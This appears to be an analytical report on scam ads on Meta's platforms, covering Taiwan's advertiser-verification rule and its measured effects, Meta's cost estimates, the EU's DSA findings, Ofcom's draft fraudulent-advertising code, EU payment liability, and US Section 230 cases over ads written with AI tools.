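The best argument in Meta's defence is that outsiders see only the ads it fails to block. If Meta blocked 99 of every 100 ads from known nudify sellers at submission, the 5,909 that Indicator found would be the remainder of about 590,000. That would be a much better record, though it would still be odd that so many ads for websites on a list got through. Meta could settle this by publishing how many ads from previously reported sellers it blocks before they run and how many it approves.

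## What checking advertisers' identities achieved

Banned scammers can return easily because Meta requires so little information from most new advertisers. To buy an ad on Facebook, a person usually needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a birthdate, according to Reuters stories that the Pulitzer Prizes reprint. With advertiser verification, the platform checks that name against official documents before it accepts the ad.

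### How a check works

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs lists the acceptable identity checks in its standard for ad platforms, *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*. The advertiser and whoever pays for the ad must each send a copy of an identity document. A person can use an identity card, passport or driving licence, and a company can use its registration papers. Because anyone could send a stolen copy, the platform must also confirm the sender's identity in another way, such as a one-time passcode, a matching bank account, or a video in which the applicant holds the document and answers random questions. Agents must show their own papers and proof that the client authorised them.

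Identity checks don't examine the ad's content. A platform that can't tell a deepfake of a businessman from real footage can still refuse to run the ad until the buyer proves who they are, so the checks don't depend on the accuracy of forensic detectors. AI affects them only if the applicant uses it to forge identity documents or the face in the verification video.

Verification makes it harder for a banned advertiser to return under a new name and deters people who don't want the police to find them, but it doesn't establish that an ad is honest. A licence check is stricter. Since 2022, Google has let only firms authorised by Taiwan's regulators advertise financial services there, according to 劉 (2024), a Taiwanese financial journalist.

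Scammers seem to be concentrated among unverified advertisers. In a 2022 analysis, Meta's staff estimated that 70% of new advertisers were promoting scams, banned goods or "low quality" products. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. In Taiwan, unverified advertisers produced twice as much problematic advertising as those who had submitted their details, according to the Reuters story in Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine.

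### Taiwan's rule and the threatened fine

In 2023 Taiwan ordered social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Meta asked for and got more time, but what it did next did not satisfy the regulators. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act came into force on 31 July 2024, and the ministry named four foreign companies that had to comply, according to *Taiwan*, a briefing by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rules required platforms to verify every advertiser and funder, and to remove scam ads within 24 hours of a notice, according to Euroview's *MODA introduces anti-scam rules* (2024).

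Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened to fine it $180,000 for every unverified scam ad it ran. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta had estimated that 18% of its advertising there, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules. That implies total ad revenue in Taiwan of about $1.9 billion a year, an amount that about 10,600 fines would have equaled.

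A fine of that size also changes when a platform should ban an advertiser. If blocking an honest advertiser costs the platform $1,000 and running a scam costs it $180,000, it should block anyone with more than about a 0.6% chance of being a scammer. Few new advertisers could pass that test on a fraud score alone. Verifying them was easier, because the threatened fine covered only unverified ads. Meta verified its advertisers ahead of the deadlines.

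The fines that followed were much smaller than the threat. Taipei Times (2025) reported the first, NT$500,000 (about $17,000) for each of two ads that lacked information about the advertiser. In June 2025 the ministry fined Meta NT$15 million over 23 similar cases, or about $22,000 a case, according to Focus Taiwan. The ministry has since become stricter. In August 2026 it fined Meta NT$5 million for failing to disclose AI-made or deepfake images of people in ads and another NT$5 million for mishandling scam ads, according to SETN's *涉違詐防條例挨罰千萬 Meta：逾99%時限內處置完成*. Meta replied that it had dealt with over 99% of reported links within 24 hours.

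### Why Meta measured 29% and Taiwan 96%

Taiwan and Singapore were among the few places that required Meta to verify all advertisers, so researchers can compare them with places that did not. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads in the two countries by as much as 29%. Taiwan's ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had cut investment scam ads by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94% over the past year.

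The Ministry of Digital Affairs' figures probably come from its own scan, which since December 2023 has searched ad platforms for ads that look like known frauds. The ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026) gives newer results. The scan found 77,484 high-risk investment ads in the worst week of 2024 and an average of 388 a week in June 2026. Impersonation ads fell from 38,139 to about 670.

| Measured by | What was counted | Period | Fall |
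|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Scam ads in Taiwan and Singapore | Immediately after verification | Up to 29% |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Investment scam ads | About a year, to December 2025 | 96% |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Impersonation ads | About a year, to December 2025 | 94% |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | High-risk investment ads found per week | 2024 peak to June 2026 | 99% |
| Ministry of Digital Affairs | Impersonation ads found per week | 2024 peak to June 2026 | 98% |
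| Taiwan's police | Reported telecom and online fraud cases | August 2024 to July 2026 | 43% |
| Taiwan's police | Money lost in those cases | August 2024 to July 2026 | 71% |

Meta tried to isolate the effect of verification, whereas the ministry's figures cover everything that changed, including Taiwan's 24-hour removal rule, the scan itself and a portal where the public can report scams. The portal had received 1.1 million reports by July 2026, and officials confirmed about half as fraud. Officials have given different explanations for the decline. In June 2025 the ministry credited AI with cutting fake-celebrity ads from more than 30,000 a week to fewer than 1,000, Taipei Times reported. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, linked a similar fall to the act.

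If both figures described the same ads, verification would have left 71 of every 100 investment scam ads, and the other measures would have had to remove 67 of those 71 to reach the ministry's 96%. The other measures would then account for most of the reduction, although some of them may work better when the platform knows who the advertiser is.

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' way of counting also makes the fall look larger. It compares the worst week of 2024 with an average month, and some decline from a peak is likely anyway. Its announcement doesn't include the number of ads scanned in either period. The ministry has said elsewhere that the scan checks over 10,000 ads a day and flags about 1,000 of them, which is only about 7,000 flagged ads a week. The count may also miss scammers who change their wording.

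Meta's weekly removals of scam ads in Taiwan rose in 2026. The company removed 10.9 million between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. About 3.1 million of those came in 2026, according to King of Computer Media's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). That is about 110,000 a week in 2026, up from about 80,000 a week before. Meta may be catching a larger share of scam ads, or counting ads that it blocked because the buyer was unverified. Either way, scammers are still trying to advertise in Taiwan in large numbers.

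Police figures, which are harder for scammers to distort by rewording ads, show a real but smaller improvement. Investment fraud fell from 186 cases a day to 90 between December 2024 and March 2025, while other fraud fell by only 20%, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025). Investment scams depend heavily on ads, so this is what one would expect if the new ad rules were working. But scammers also moved to other methods. King of Computer Media reports that losses from scams using online posts and one-page shopping sites rose by 733%. Some of these scams used ordinary posts on Threads, Meta's text-based network, which advertiser checks don't cover.

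The evidence from Singapore is thinner. Its government has not published a comparable count of scam ads, and the 29% figure does not separate Singapore from Taiwan. In late 2025 the Ministry of Home Affairs still described Meta's products as the most common platforms for scammers. It asked Meta for a formal explanation and planned to broaden its verification rules. In one test, though, verification did stop Horwitz from showing his fake investment ads in Taiwan or Singapore, while Meta's system accepted every other market he chose.

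### Blocked ads moved to other countries

An advertiser can run one Meta ad in several countries on a single budget. If Meta blocks the ad in Taiwan, its software spends the money in the remaining countries. A March 2025 document described the revenue from blocked ads as "redistributed/rerouted to the remaining target countries", and added, "This would go for harm as well."

If a country's rule blocks *B* impressions of scam ads, the worldwide reduction is roughly

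*B* × (1 − *r* × *k*)

where *r* is the share of the blocked budget that moves abroad and *k* is the number of impressions the money buys there for each one it would have bought at home. Suppose Taiwan blocks 1,000 impressions and 80% of the money moves. If ads cost the same elsewhere, the world sees 200 fewer scam impressions. If they are a third cheaper, *k* is 1.5 and the world sees 200 more. Reuters reports that Meta recouped much of the lost revenue but gives no value for either quantity.

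Displacement also biases comparisons between places with and without verification. Suppose Taiwan and a neighbour each have 1,000 scam ads, and verification cuts Taiwan's number to 710. If half of the blocked ads move to the neighbour, its total rises to 1,145. A researcher who used the neighbour as a comparison would conclude that the rule prevented 435 scam ads, three times the true figure of 145.

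How much scam advertising moves to other countries probably depends on the type of scam. An ad in which a Taiwanese stock-picker speaks Mandarin would be little use in Brazil, while an ad for a fake shop could work almost anywhere. Some scammers may also stop targeting Taiwan without spending the money elsewhere.

Meta's staff concluded that verification had to be "enforced globally" to stop scams from moving elsewhere. In late 2024 they planned to announce a goal of verifying all advertisers, but Meta postponed the announcement and then cancelled it. Reuters found no explanation in the documents. According to the documents, Meta would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it, and would delay such laws with voluntary schemes and requests for more time. The search clean-up in Japan was part of the same effort. Stone denied that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

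### What it would cost Meta

Meta estimated that universal verification would cost about $2 billion to introduce and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost it up to 4.8% of total revenue. That is up to $7.9 billion a year, based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion.

The estimated $7.9 billion revenue loss is an upper limit, and part of it is money Meta should not have been earning. Meta made about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" scam ads, and scammers who couldn't pass a check would account for some of the loss. In 2024, 55% of Meta's ad revenue came from verified sources, so about $74 billion came from unverified ones. The estimated loss is only about 11% of that, which implies that most advertisers would stay.

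A company that verifies advertisers for Google quoted Meta at least $20 per advertiser. According to the documents, Meta found this too expensive, but a spokesperson said Meta turned the supplier down because its process was too slow. At $20 each, $2 billion would pay for 100 million checks, so the estimate probably includes much more than the checks. Staff also worried about losing sales of "Verified for Business", a badge that costs up to $349.99 a month.

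The burden on small firms is a better objection than the cost to Meta. A bakery that spends $50 on one ad might not bother if it had to upload papers and wait. Some honest sellers have no company registration, though Taiwan lets individuals use a driving licence or health insurance card. Reuters does not report how many honest Taiwanese firms stopped advertising, which would be the best evidence of this burden. Exempting small spenders would help them but also encourage scammers to split their budgets among many small accounts.

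### Forged papers and rented names

Stone told Reuters that verification is "not a silver bullet", and Meta's own 29% figure is consistent with this. The Tech Transparency Project's findings also support his point, since it found 63 fake-benefit advertisers buying ads in a category that already required an identity check. Meta had removed ads from all 63 but let many continue advertising, so the main failure there was that it didn't act sufficiently on what it knew.

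Propellerfish, a consultancy that Meta hired to study its Chinese ad business, found that advertisers there used AI tools to make fake documents in case Meta tried to verify them. A bank match or live video should stop many forgeries, because a convincing passport image doesn't give a scammer a working bank account. Neither method would stop a scammer who paid a real person to pass the check. A commentary in Taipei Times warned in February 2025 that scammers could also use shell companies and overseas firms.

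Meta reported a marketing company in Tainan, Taiwan, that was publishing large numbers of ads impersonating investment experts, and prosecutors broke up the group behind it. A company like that would have little trouble producing registration papers. King of Computer Media reports that Meta disabled more than 40,000 ad accounts involved in fraud in Taiwan in the first half of 2026, well after the identity-check rule took effect. Some may have been unverified accounts that never got an ad through, but the total is large enough that many scammers were probably passing the check. The ministry now wants platforms to check high-risk accounts more strictly and to find accounts linked to banned ones.

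Renting a name still costs a scammer money, and how much that matters depends on how quickly the platform bans the name. A $200 name adds $200 to the cost of an ad if Meta bans it after one ad, but only 40 cents per ad if it lasts for 500. The affiliates in the Scam Empire files earned about $1,000 per victim and could afford either, provided the single ad found a victim. Verification would therefore be more effective on a platform that bans quickly than on one that lets large advertisers collect hundreds of strikes.

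### Where Google and Meta stand

Google began phasing in verification for all advertisers in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90% of them. Propellerfish reported that Google required thorough identity checks in China and that Meta enforced its rules less consistently. In the second quarter of 2025, Meta removed 26,074 scam ads in Taiwan and Google removed 418, according to police figures in the Taipei Times. Verification may explain part of that gap, but by then both companies were subject to the same rule in Taiwan, and scam ads are easier to find on Meta.

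Meta aims for verified advertisers to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70% in March, according to its *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026). The company says it will verify advertisers in the highest-risk categories and leave out only low-risk ones, "like your local ice cream shop".

Google's 90% figure is a share of advertisers, while Meta's is a share of revenue, which comes disproportionately from big firms. If ten of a platform's 1,000 advertisers brought in 90% of its revenue, it could meet Meta's target by verifying only those ten.

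Ten percent of Meta's 2025 revenue would be about $20 billion, nearly three times what it was earning from higher-risk scam ads. Meta could therefore meet its target even if all of those ads came from unverified accounts. Whether they do will depend on how well Meta can tell an ice cream shop from a scammer who is posing as one or has taken over the shop's page.

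## What the law requires of platforms and how it is enforced

According to its internal documents, Meta would verify every advertiser only where lawmakers required it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risk of scam ads. The UK's Online Safety Act requires them to prevent fraudulent ads, under a code that Ofcom is still drafting. A reform of EU payment law would make platforms repay some of what victims lose. By early December 2026, no platform had paid a fine for scam ads under any of these laws. The United States has no comparable statute, and people there have taken their complaints to court.

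### The EU's duty to assess and reduce risk

The DSA protects a platform from liability for other people's illegal content, including scam ads, if it doesn't know about the content and acts quickly once it does. But Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to assess at least once a year how their services could spread illegal content, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against that risk. The European Commission therefore has to show that a platform's assessment was poor or its measures were weak, not that a particular ad was a fraud.

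The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. It says that millions of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram generated billions of impressions in the EU. It doesn't explain how it counted them, but the scale is plausible. Gen Digital's 23-day count, which covered only ads with English text, works out at over two billion impressions a year for the EU alone.

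The Commission found that Meta had not properly assessed how likely or how severe the harm from scam ads was, and had not sufficiently studied recurring scam tactics. Its example is ads with AI-made or altered content that impersonates public figures and falsely suggests they profited from an investment. Users who click usually land on a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details. The Commission's complaint is about the use of famous faces to sell investment offers, not about a failure to recognise AI content as such.

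It also found Meta's countermeasures inadequate. Scammers create fake accounts to post large numbers of ads, often automatically, and Meta did not introduce or adapt measures to detect them. Meta also did not give users adequate tools for reporting scam ads.

Probably the most damaging finding is that Meta itself had identified the risk, and that the risk stayed largely unchanged over its first four annual assessments. That makes it hard for Meta to argue that it didn't know. It could still argue that scammers adapted as fast as its defences improved, and it has said that user reports of scam ads fell by more than half in 15 months. The Commission would have to explain how reports could fall that much while the risk stayed largely unchanged.

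The Commission suggests six remedies:

- finding out who is behind each ad, for example through advertiser verification
- letting users easily report large numbers of suspected scam ads
- basing risk assessments on the best available evidence about scammers' tactics
- sharing warning signs with trusted outsiders, including banks, before harm occurs
- training and resourcing human reviewers to recognise scam ads
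- detecting scam ads effectively, both before and after they run

Easier bulk reporting would help groups like Debunk.org. Verification would help too, though in Meta's tests it cut scam ads by no more than 29%. The Commission doesn't propose a maximum prevalence of scam ads, so it and Meta could keep disagreeing about whether the measures are effective.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to an Associated Press report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026). Meta can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, a body of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Meta could also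 offer binding commitments, as TikTok did over its ad library.

The DSA sets no deadline for ending a case. After preliminary findings, TikTok's ad library case took about seven months to end in binding commitments, and X's case took about 17 months to end in a fine. At those speeds, the Meta case would end between July 2027 and May 2028.

### The UK's duty to prevent fraudulent ads

The Online Safety Act 2023 covers fraudulent ads more directly. It requires the largest social platforms and search engines to use proportionate systems designed to prevent people from encountering these ads, minimise how long any that get through stay up, and remove them swiftly once the companies know about them. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) sets out what the regulator thinks platforms should do to comply.

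Under the Act, an ad is fraudulent only if someone paid for it to run and it amounts to a listed offence, such as fraud or certain financial crimes. These duties do not cover ordinary posts, even if they contain the same deepfake as an ad. On a search engine, the page that opens after one click counts as part of the ad, but later pages do not. On a social platform, the landing page is only evidence that the platform may take into account.

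Reviewers would struggle to decide quickly whether an ad is a crime, so Ofcom would let a platform apply its own advertising rules instead, provided those rules prohibit the frauds the platform suspects. A platform therefore could not safely rely on rules that missed as many scams as Meta's did in the Singapore sample.

The draft contains nearly 40 measures, according to PPC Land's *Ofcom proposes scam ad code* (2026). Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation Summary of each section* (2026) lists them, and several address weaknesses described in earlier sections:

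| Proposed measure | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|
| Check that advertisers work for the person or firm they claim to represent | Scammers run ads in the name of real companies |
| Check that financial advertisers have legal permission before any UK user sees the ad | Ad review has to judge whether an investment offer is honest |
| Ban account holders who post fraudulent ads and take reasonable steps to keep them out | Meta let some large advertisers collect more than 500 strikes |
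| Treat a complaint as a reason to suspect an ad, unless it is manifestly unfounded | Platforms ignored or rejected many reports |
| Run an ad library with searches by keyword and exact phrase | Google's library has no keyword search |
| Test AI ad-making tools for ways to create fraudulent ads | Meta's tool offered Horwitz misleading variants |

The financial check looks like the strongest measure against fake investment ads, because a reviewer can look up a licence without judging the ad. It would not stop someone who had taken over a licensed firm's account, so Ofcom also proposes stronger account security.

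Ofcom's *Risk, governance and control* explains how a platform would test its AI tool before launch, after launch and at regular intervals, for example by having staff try to make it produce scams. The platform would record how many fraudulent ads the tool made and how testers got past its safeguards, then fix the problems. If the tool produced ads showing well-known people, the platform might add a filter. One company told Ofcom that it had restricted, for fraud-related reasons, some campaigns made partly with its own tool. Testing of this kind should have caught the "proven system" line that Meta's tool suggested to Horwitz, if the testers had given it an offer as implausible as his.

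Ofcom also commissioned the report by Gurley and Allen, whose interviewees thought platforms were often too lenient and could do more to check advertisers. They argued that checks don't have to be perfect, as long as they make fraud more trouble than it's worth. Scammers test several platforms and choose the easiest, so a code that binds all the big platforms should work better than one company acting alone. Identity checks cost a platform money in the short term, which is one reason the interviewees saw a role for regulators. These are informed opinions, not measurements, and Ofcom says it doesn't necessarily share them.

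The draft code's main weakness is that it prescribes procedures rather than results. Platforms would set their own performance targets for ad moderation, and under the Act a platform that takes the measures in a code counts as having met its duty. A platform could therefore follow the code and still show many scam ads. But a platform could also meet a fixed target for the number of scam ads by defining scams narrowly. Gurley and Allen warn that public reporting requirements can tempt platforms to change the standards they are judged by, and want auditors and researchers to be able to check the figures.

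Ofcom's consultation ran from 10 July to 2 October 2026. Ofcom planned a separate consultation on automated detection for autumn 2026 and intends to publish final decisions by mid-2027. Parliament then has a chance to reject the code, so enforcement is unlikely before the second half of 2027. The maximum fine under the Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

### Making platforms pay for victims' losses

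Shops pay fees known as chargebacks when customers dispute their purchases. Ofcom points out that a platform that sold an ad to a fake shop can avoid such penalties.

The EU's payment services reform would partly change that. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on 27 November 2025, but both institutions still had to adopt the text formally, and a transition period would follow. The liability rule did not yet apply in December 2026.

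Under the deal, a bank that has refunded a fraud victim can recover the money from an online platform if someone had told the platform about the fraudulent content and the platform had not removed it. Suppose a consumer group reports a fake investment ad on Monday, the platform leaves it up, and a user clicks on it on Thursday and loses €5,000. If the bank refunds the user, it can claim the €5,000 from the platform. If the user had clicked the day before the report, the platform would owe nothing.

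This rule gives platforms a strong reason to act on reports but much less reason to look for unreported scams. Meta took 75 hours on average to decide on Debunk.org's reports, and under the rule it could be liable for any refunded losses during that delay.

The rule also applies only after the bank has refunded the customer. Without a refund, the platform would owe the bank nothing. The deal guarantees a full refund when a scammer poses as the customer's own bank, provided the customer reports it to the police. Someone who willingly sent money to a fake Elon Musk scheme would have a weaker claim, which would depend on whether the bank had failed to take proper precautions against fraud. Many victims of celebrity-bait ads could therefore fall outside the rule. Another part of the deal might help them more. It requires financial advertisers to show very large platforms that they are legally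 authorised, much like Ofcom's proposed check.

Banks would also have to connect a payment to a particular ad. They have some of the necessary data. JPMorgan Chase traced nearly half of the scams its customers reported on the payment service Zelle between the summers of 2023 and 2024 to Meta's platforms, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by the County of Santa Clara. Identifying the ad is harder, especially after the platform has removed it and its library no longer shows it.

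### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Meta's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2026) sets out the usual defence, which is that Meta runs an online service, other people created the ads, and deciding which ads to show or remove is what a publisher does. If a court accepts all three points, it dismisses the claim, even if Meta could easily have spotted the scam.

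The defence often succeeds. A federal judge in Maryland has dismissed two suits against Meta by the same plaintiff, one over counterfeit coins and the other over property scams, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*. Google also benefited in September 2026, when a judge dismissed a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps in its Play Store, though the plaintiffs may file an amended version, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*.

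Plaintiffs have tried two main ways around Section 230. Some sue over the platform's own promises. In 2024 a federal appeals court let Facebook users pursue a claim that Meta had broken its terms of service by failing to police ads, and the trial judge later refused Meta's renewed request to dismiss the case, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits*. Others argue that the platform helped create the ad. Section 230 protects a service only from liability for information provided by others, and anyone partly responsible for creating or developing information counts as a provider of it.

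### When the platform's AI writes the ad

Generative AI has strengthened the second argument, because a platform's tools can now write text and create images that the advertiser never supplied. In 2024 a judge refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining magnate whose likeness scammers had used in cryptocurrency ads. The judge held that Meta's role in optimising and generating the ads raised factual questions that Section 230 could not settle. The case is now in discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, according to American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*.

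On 24 March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal court in northern California, decided two similar cases in opposite ways. In both, scammers allegedly used Facebook ads to persuade people to buy obscure Chinese shares, then sold their own at the inflated price. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors said they had clicked on ads showing well-known business figures such as Kevin O'Leary of *Shark Tank*, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026). They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool to generate text and images.

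Seeborg refused to dismiss the Bouck investors' claims under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the wording without the scammers' input, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". In the companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, people whose likenesses scammers had used argued only that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg dismissed that claim because the scammers alone had chosen to lie and Meta's distribution tools were neutral. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, suggests one reading of the two rulings: Section 230 may offer little protection for anything new that a generative model writes.

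In the Bouck ruling, Seeborg also wrote that "even a cursory look" at the ad would raise suspicion of fraud. Meta argued that no person had looked because software did the review. Seeborg called that response "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use the software. Goldman, a law professor, thinks Seeborg passed too quickly over the hard question of when a company "knows" something that only its software has processed. The answer could matter a great deal for a company that scores advertisers for fraud, because having a 90% fraud score on file is much closer to knowledge than having approved an ad that passed every check.

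There are good arguments for and against calling a platform the co-author of a scam ad that its AI tool helped write. Meta's tool did not invent the fraud, and the sentence "start earning a steady weekly income" might be true in an honest firm's ad. A spelling checker also improves a scammer's text, and few people would call its maker a co-author. But a spelling checker doesn't add claims, whereas Meta's tool suggested the words "proven system" to Horwitz, a claim about the investment that he had not written. It would therefore be sensible to distinguish tools that polish or resize an ad from tools that add factual claims or invented people, though many tools do both.

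Meta's terms now make advertisers responsible for what its AI adds to their ads. Those terms may let Meta recover money from an advertiser, but scam victims did not agree to them as advertisers, and a scammer using a false name is unlikely to reimburse anyone.

The plaintiffs in the Bouck case had won on Section 230, but on 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998, which blocks many state-law class actions over false statements in share dealing. He reasoned that if Meta had helped write the false ads, the suit was about Meta's misstatements to share buyers, which federal securities law governs. If the misstatements had not mattered to the buyers, the claims failed anyway. Another judge dismissed two related cases on the same ground in July.

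That obstacle probably affects only some scam ads, because the 1998 act covers nationally traded securities and so should not block claims over made-up trading platforms, fake shops or miracle cures. Forrest's case, which concerns cryptocurrency, is ongoing. The Bouck investors could also try a federal securities claim, though Goldman thinks it would be very hard to win.

*Meta invokes Section 230 to kill fake-ad lawsuit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Suddeth's side tried again and Meta again invoked Section 230. In August a judge called Meta's arguments against two financial professionals whom scammers had impersonated "very compelling", according to Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads*. No American court has yet held Meta liable for a scam ad on the ground that Meta's AI helped write it. The rulings against Meta let cases proceed on the assumption that the plaintiffs'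 allegations were true.

### Suits on behalf of the public

The County of Santa Clara sued Meta on 11 May 2026 on behalf of the people of California, under the state's laws on false advertising and unfair competition. The county uses both ways around Section 230. It argues that Meta's tools actively help create scam ads, and cites Meta's statement that more than a million advertisers had used its generative AI to make over 15 million ads in a month. It also points out that Meta warns in its terms that the tools may produce "misleading" output.

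The county's other argument concerns Meta's own statements. Meta tells the public that it removes content that breaks its rules "as soon as we become aware of it", but its staff estimated in 2023 that it ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid scam reports. Meta also called the marketing firms in its partner directory "trusted experts", though one advertised rented accounts and "black hat" services and another offered to reverse advertising bans. Meta wrote those endorsements itself, so Section 230 should be less of an obstacle to this argument than to a claim that Meta failed to remove an ad.

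The Consumer Federation of America (2026) sued Meta on 21 April 2026 in a local court in Washington, DC, accusing the company of misleading the city's Facebook users about its part in fraud. The federation seeks damages, Meta's illegal profits and a court order requiring Meta to change its practices. Its lawyers emphasise Meta's penalty bids, according to Tech Justice Law's *Consumer Federation of America v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

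Meta asked the court on 15 June to dismiss the suit. It argues that every Facebook user has agreed to bring disputes in California, so a group representing those users can't sue in Washington. It also argues that the suit is about other people's ads, however the federation labels its claims, and notes that the federation does not allege that Meta created any of them. Meta says it never promised to catch every violation, since it tells users that its "enforcement isn't perfect" and that review may miss some. Winters, writing for the federation, replies that users accept long terms through a tiny box at sign-up, and that Meta can change those terms at any time.

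Meta's argument about California could end the case without a ruling on scam ads. Judges in Washington have dismissed similar suits against hotel and car-rental companies, and two of those decisions were on appeal when Meta filed its motion. The county avoids this problem because it sued in California. Its suit is also not a class action, so the law that ended the Bouck case is less likely to apply.

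The US Virgin Islands sued Meta before either of them, in December 2025. Its attorney general accuses the company of knowingly profiting from scam ads and failing to protect children, and also draws on the internal documents that Reuters reported.

### The evidence behind the cases

The Commission says it used published outside evidence, Meta's answers to its information requests, and complaints passed on by the Irish, Czech and Austrian regulators. The Austrian regulator had commissioned the study of 634,000 misleading ads, but the Commission doesn't say whether it relied on that study. BEUC's *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns* says the findings followed evidence BEUC had shared. Ofcom drew on research, interviews and formal information requests to platforms.

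The American suits depend much more on leaks. The County of Santa Clara says its allegations rest on its lawyers' investigation and publicly available documents, and most of its claims about Meta's thresholds, revenue limits and strikes come from Reuters and The Wall Street Journal. To prove those claims at trial, it would need the leaked documents or witnesses who can confirm them. Discovery could provide both, and might show whether Meta is right that the leaked documents are selective.

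Neither the Commission nor the county gives a catch rate. They don't need one under the DSA and the consumer protection laws, because the cases depend on what Meta knew, did and said. But a court or regulator setting the size of a penalty would want to know how many scams better review would have stopped.

### Penalties compared with the revenue at stake

According to the documents the county cites, Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion in 2024 and concluded that these "would be much smaller" than the company's revenue from scam ads. The fines so far have been even smaller, but the legal maximums are much larger.

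| Penalty or cost | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's June 2025 fine on Meta over 23 ad cases | About $0.5 million | Imposed |
| EU fine on X, partly over its ad library | €120 million | Imposed, under appeal |
| Fines Meta's staff expected in 2024 | Up to $1 billion | Internal forecast |
| Liability for scam losses in Europe and the UK | Up to $9.3 billion | Meta's internal estimate of possible rules |
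| DSA maximum, 6% of worldwide turnover | About $12 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue | Possible after a final decision |
| UK maximum, 10% of worldwide revenue | About $20 billion on Meta's 2025 revenue | Possible once the duties apply |

The Commission must make any fine proportionate to the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, so the fine could be below the $12 billion maximum. It also has to be weighed against Meta's European revenue from higher-risk scam ads, which the documents don't report separately. If a quarter of the $7 billion a year that Meta earned from these ads came from the EU, that would be $7 billion over the four years covered by the risk assessments that the Commission criticises. Even the maximum fine would then outweigh the revenue only if Meta thought it had more than a 58% chance of paying it.

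That calculation overstates what Meta gains, because another advertiser would usually buy the space if Meta blocked a scam. If honest ads replaced half the scam revenue, the break-even chance would fall to 29%. Even a certain fine of $1 billion would be less than the remaining $3.5 billion.

California allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation of its unfair competition law. At that maximum, about 2.8 million violations would cost Meta as much as it earns in a year from higher-risk scam ads. Scam ads get far more impressions than that, 15 billion a day worldwide, but the court would decide what counts as one violation, and only conduct affecting Californians is likely to count.

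Unlike a fine, liability for losses grows with the harm. An affiliate in the Scam Empire files might spend a few hundred dollars on ads to find a victim who loses $8,300. If Meta had to repay one such loss in ten, the expected cost would be $830 per victim, which could exceed what it earned from the ads. The EU deal would cover only some of these losses.
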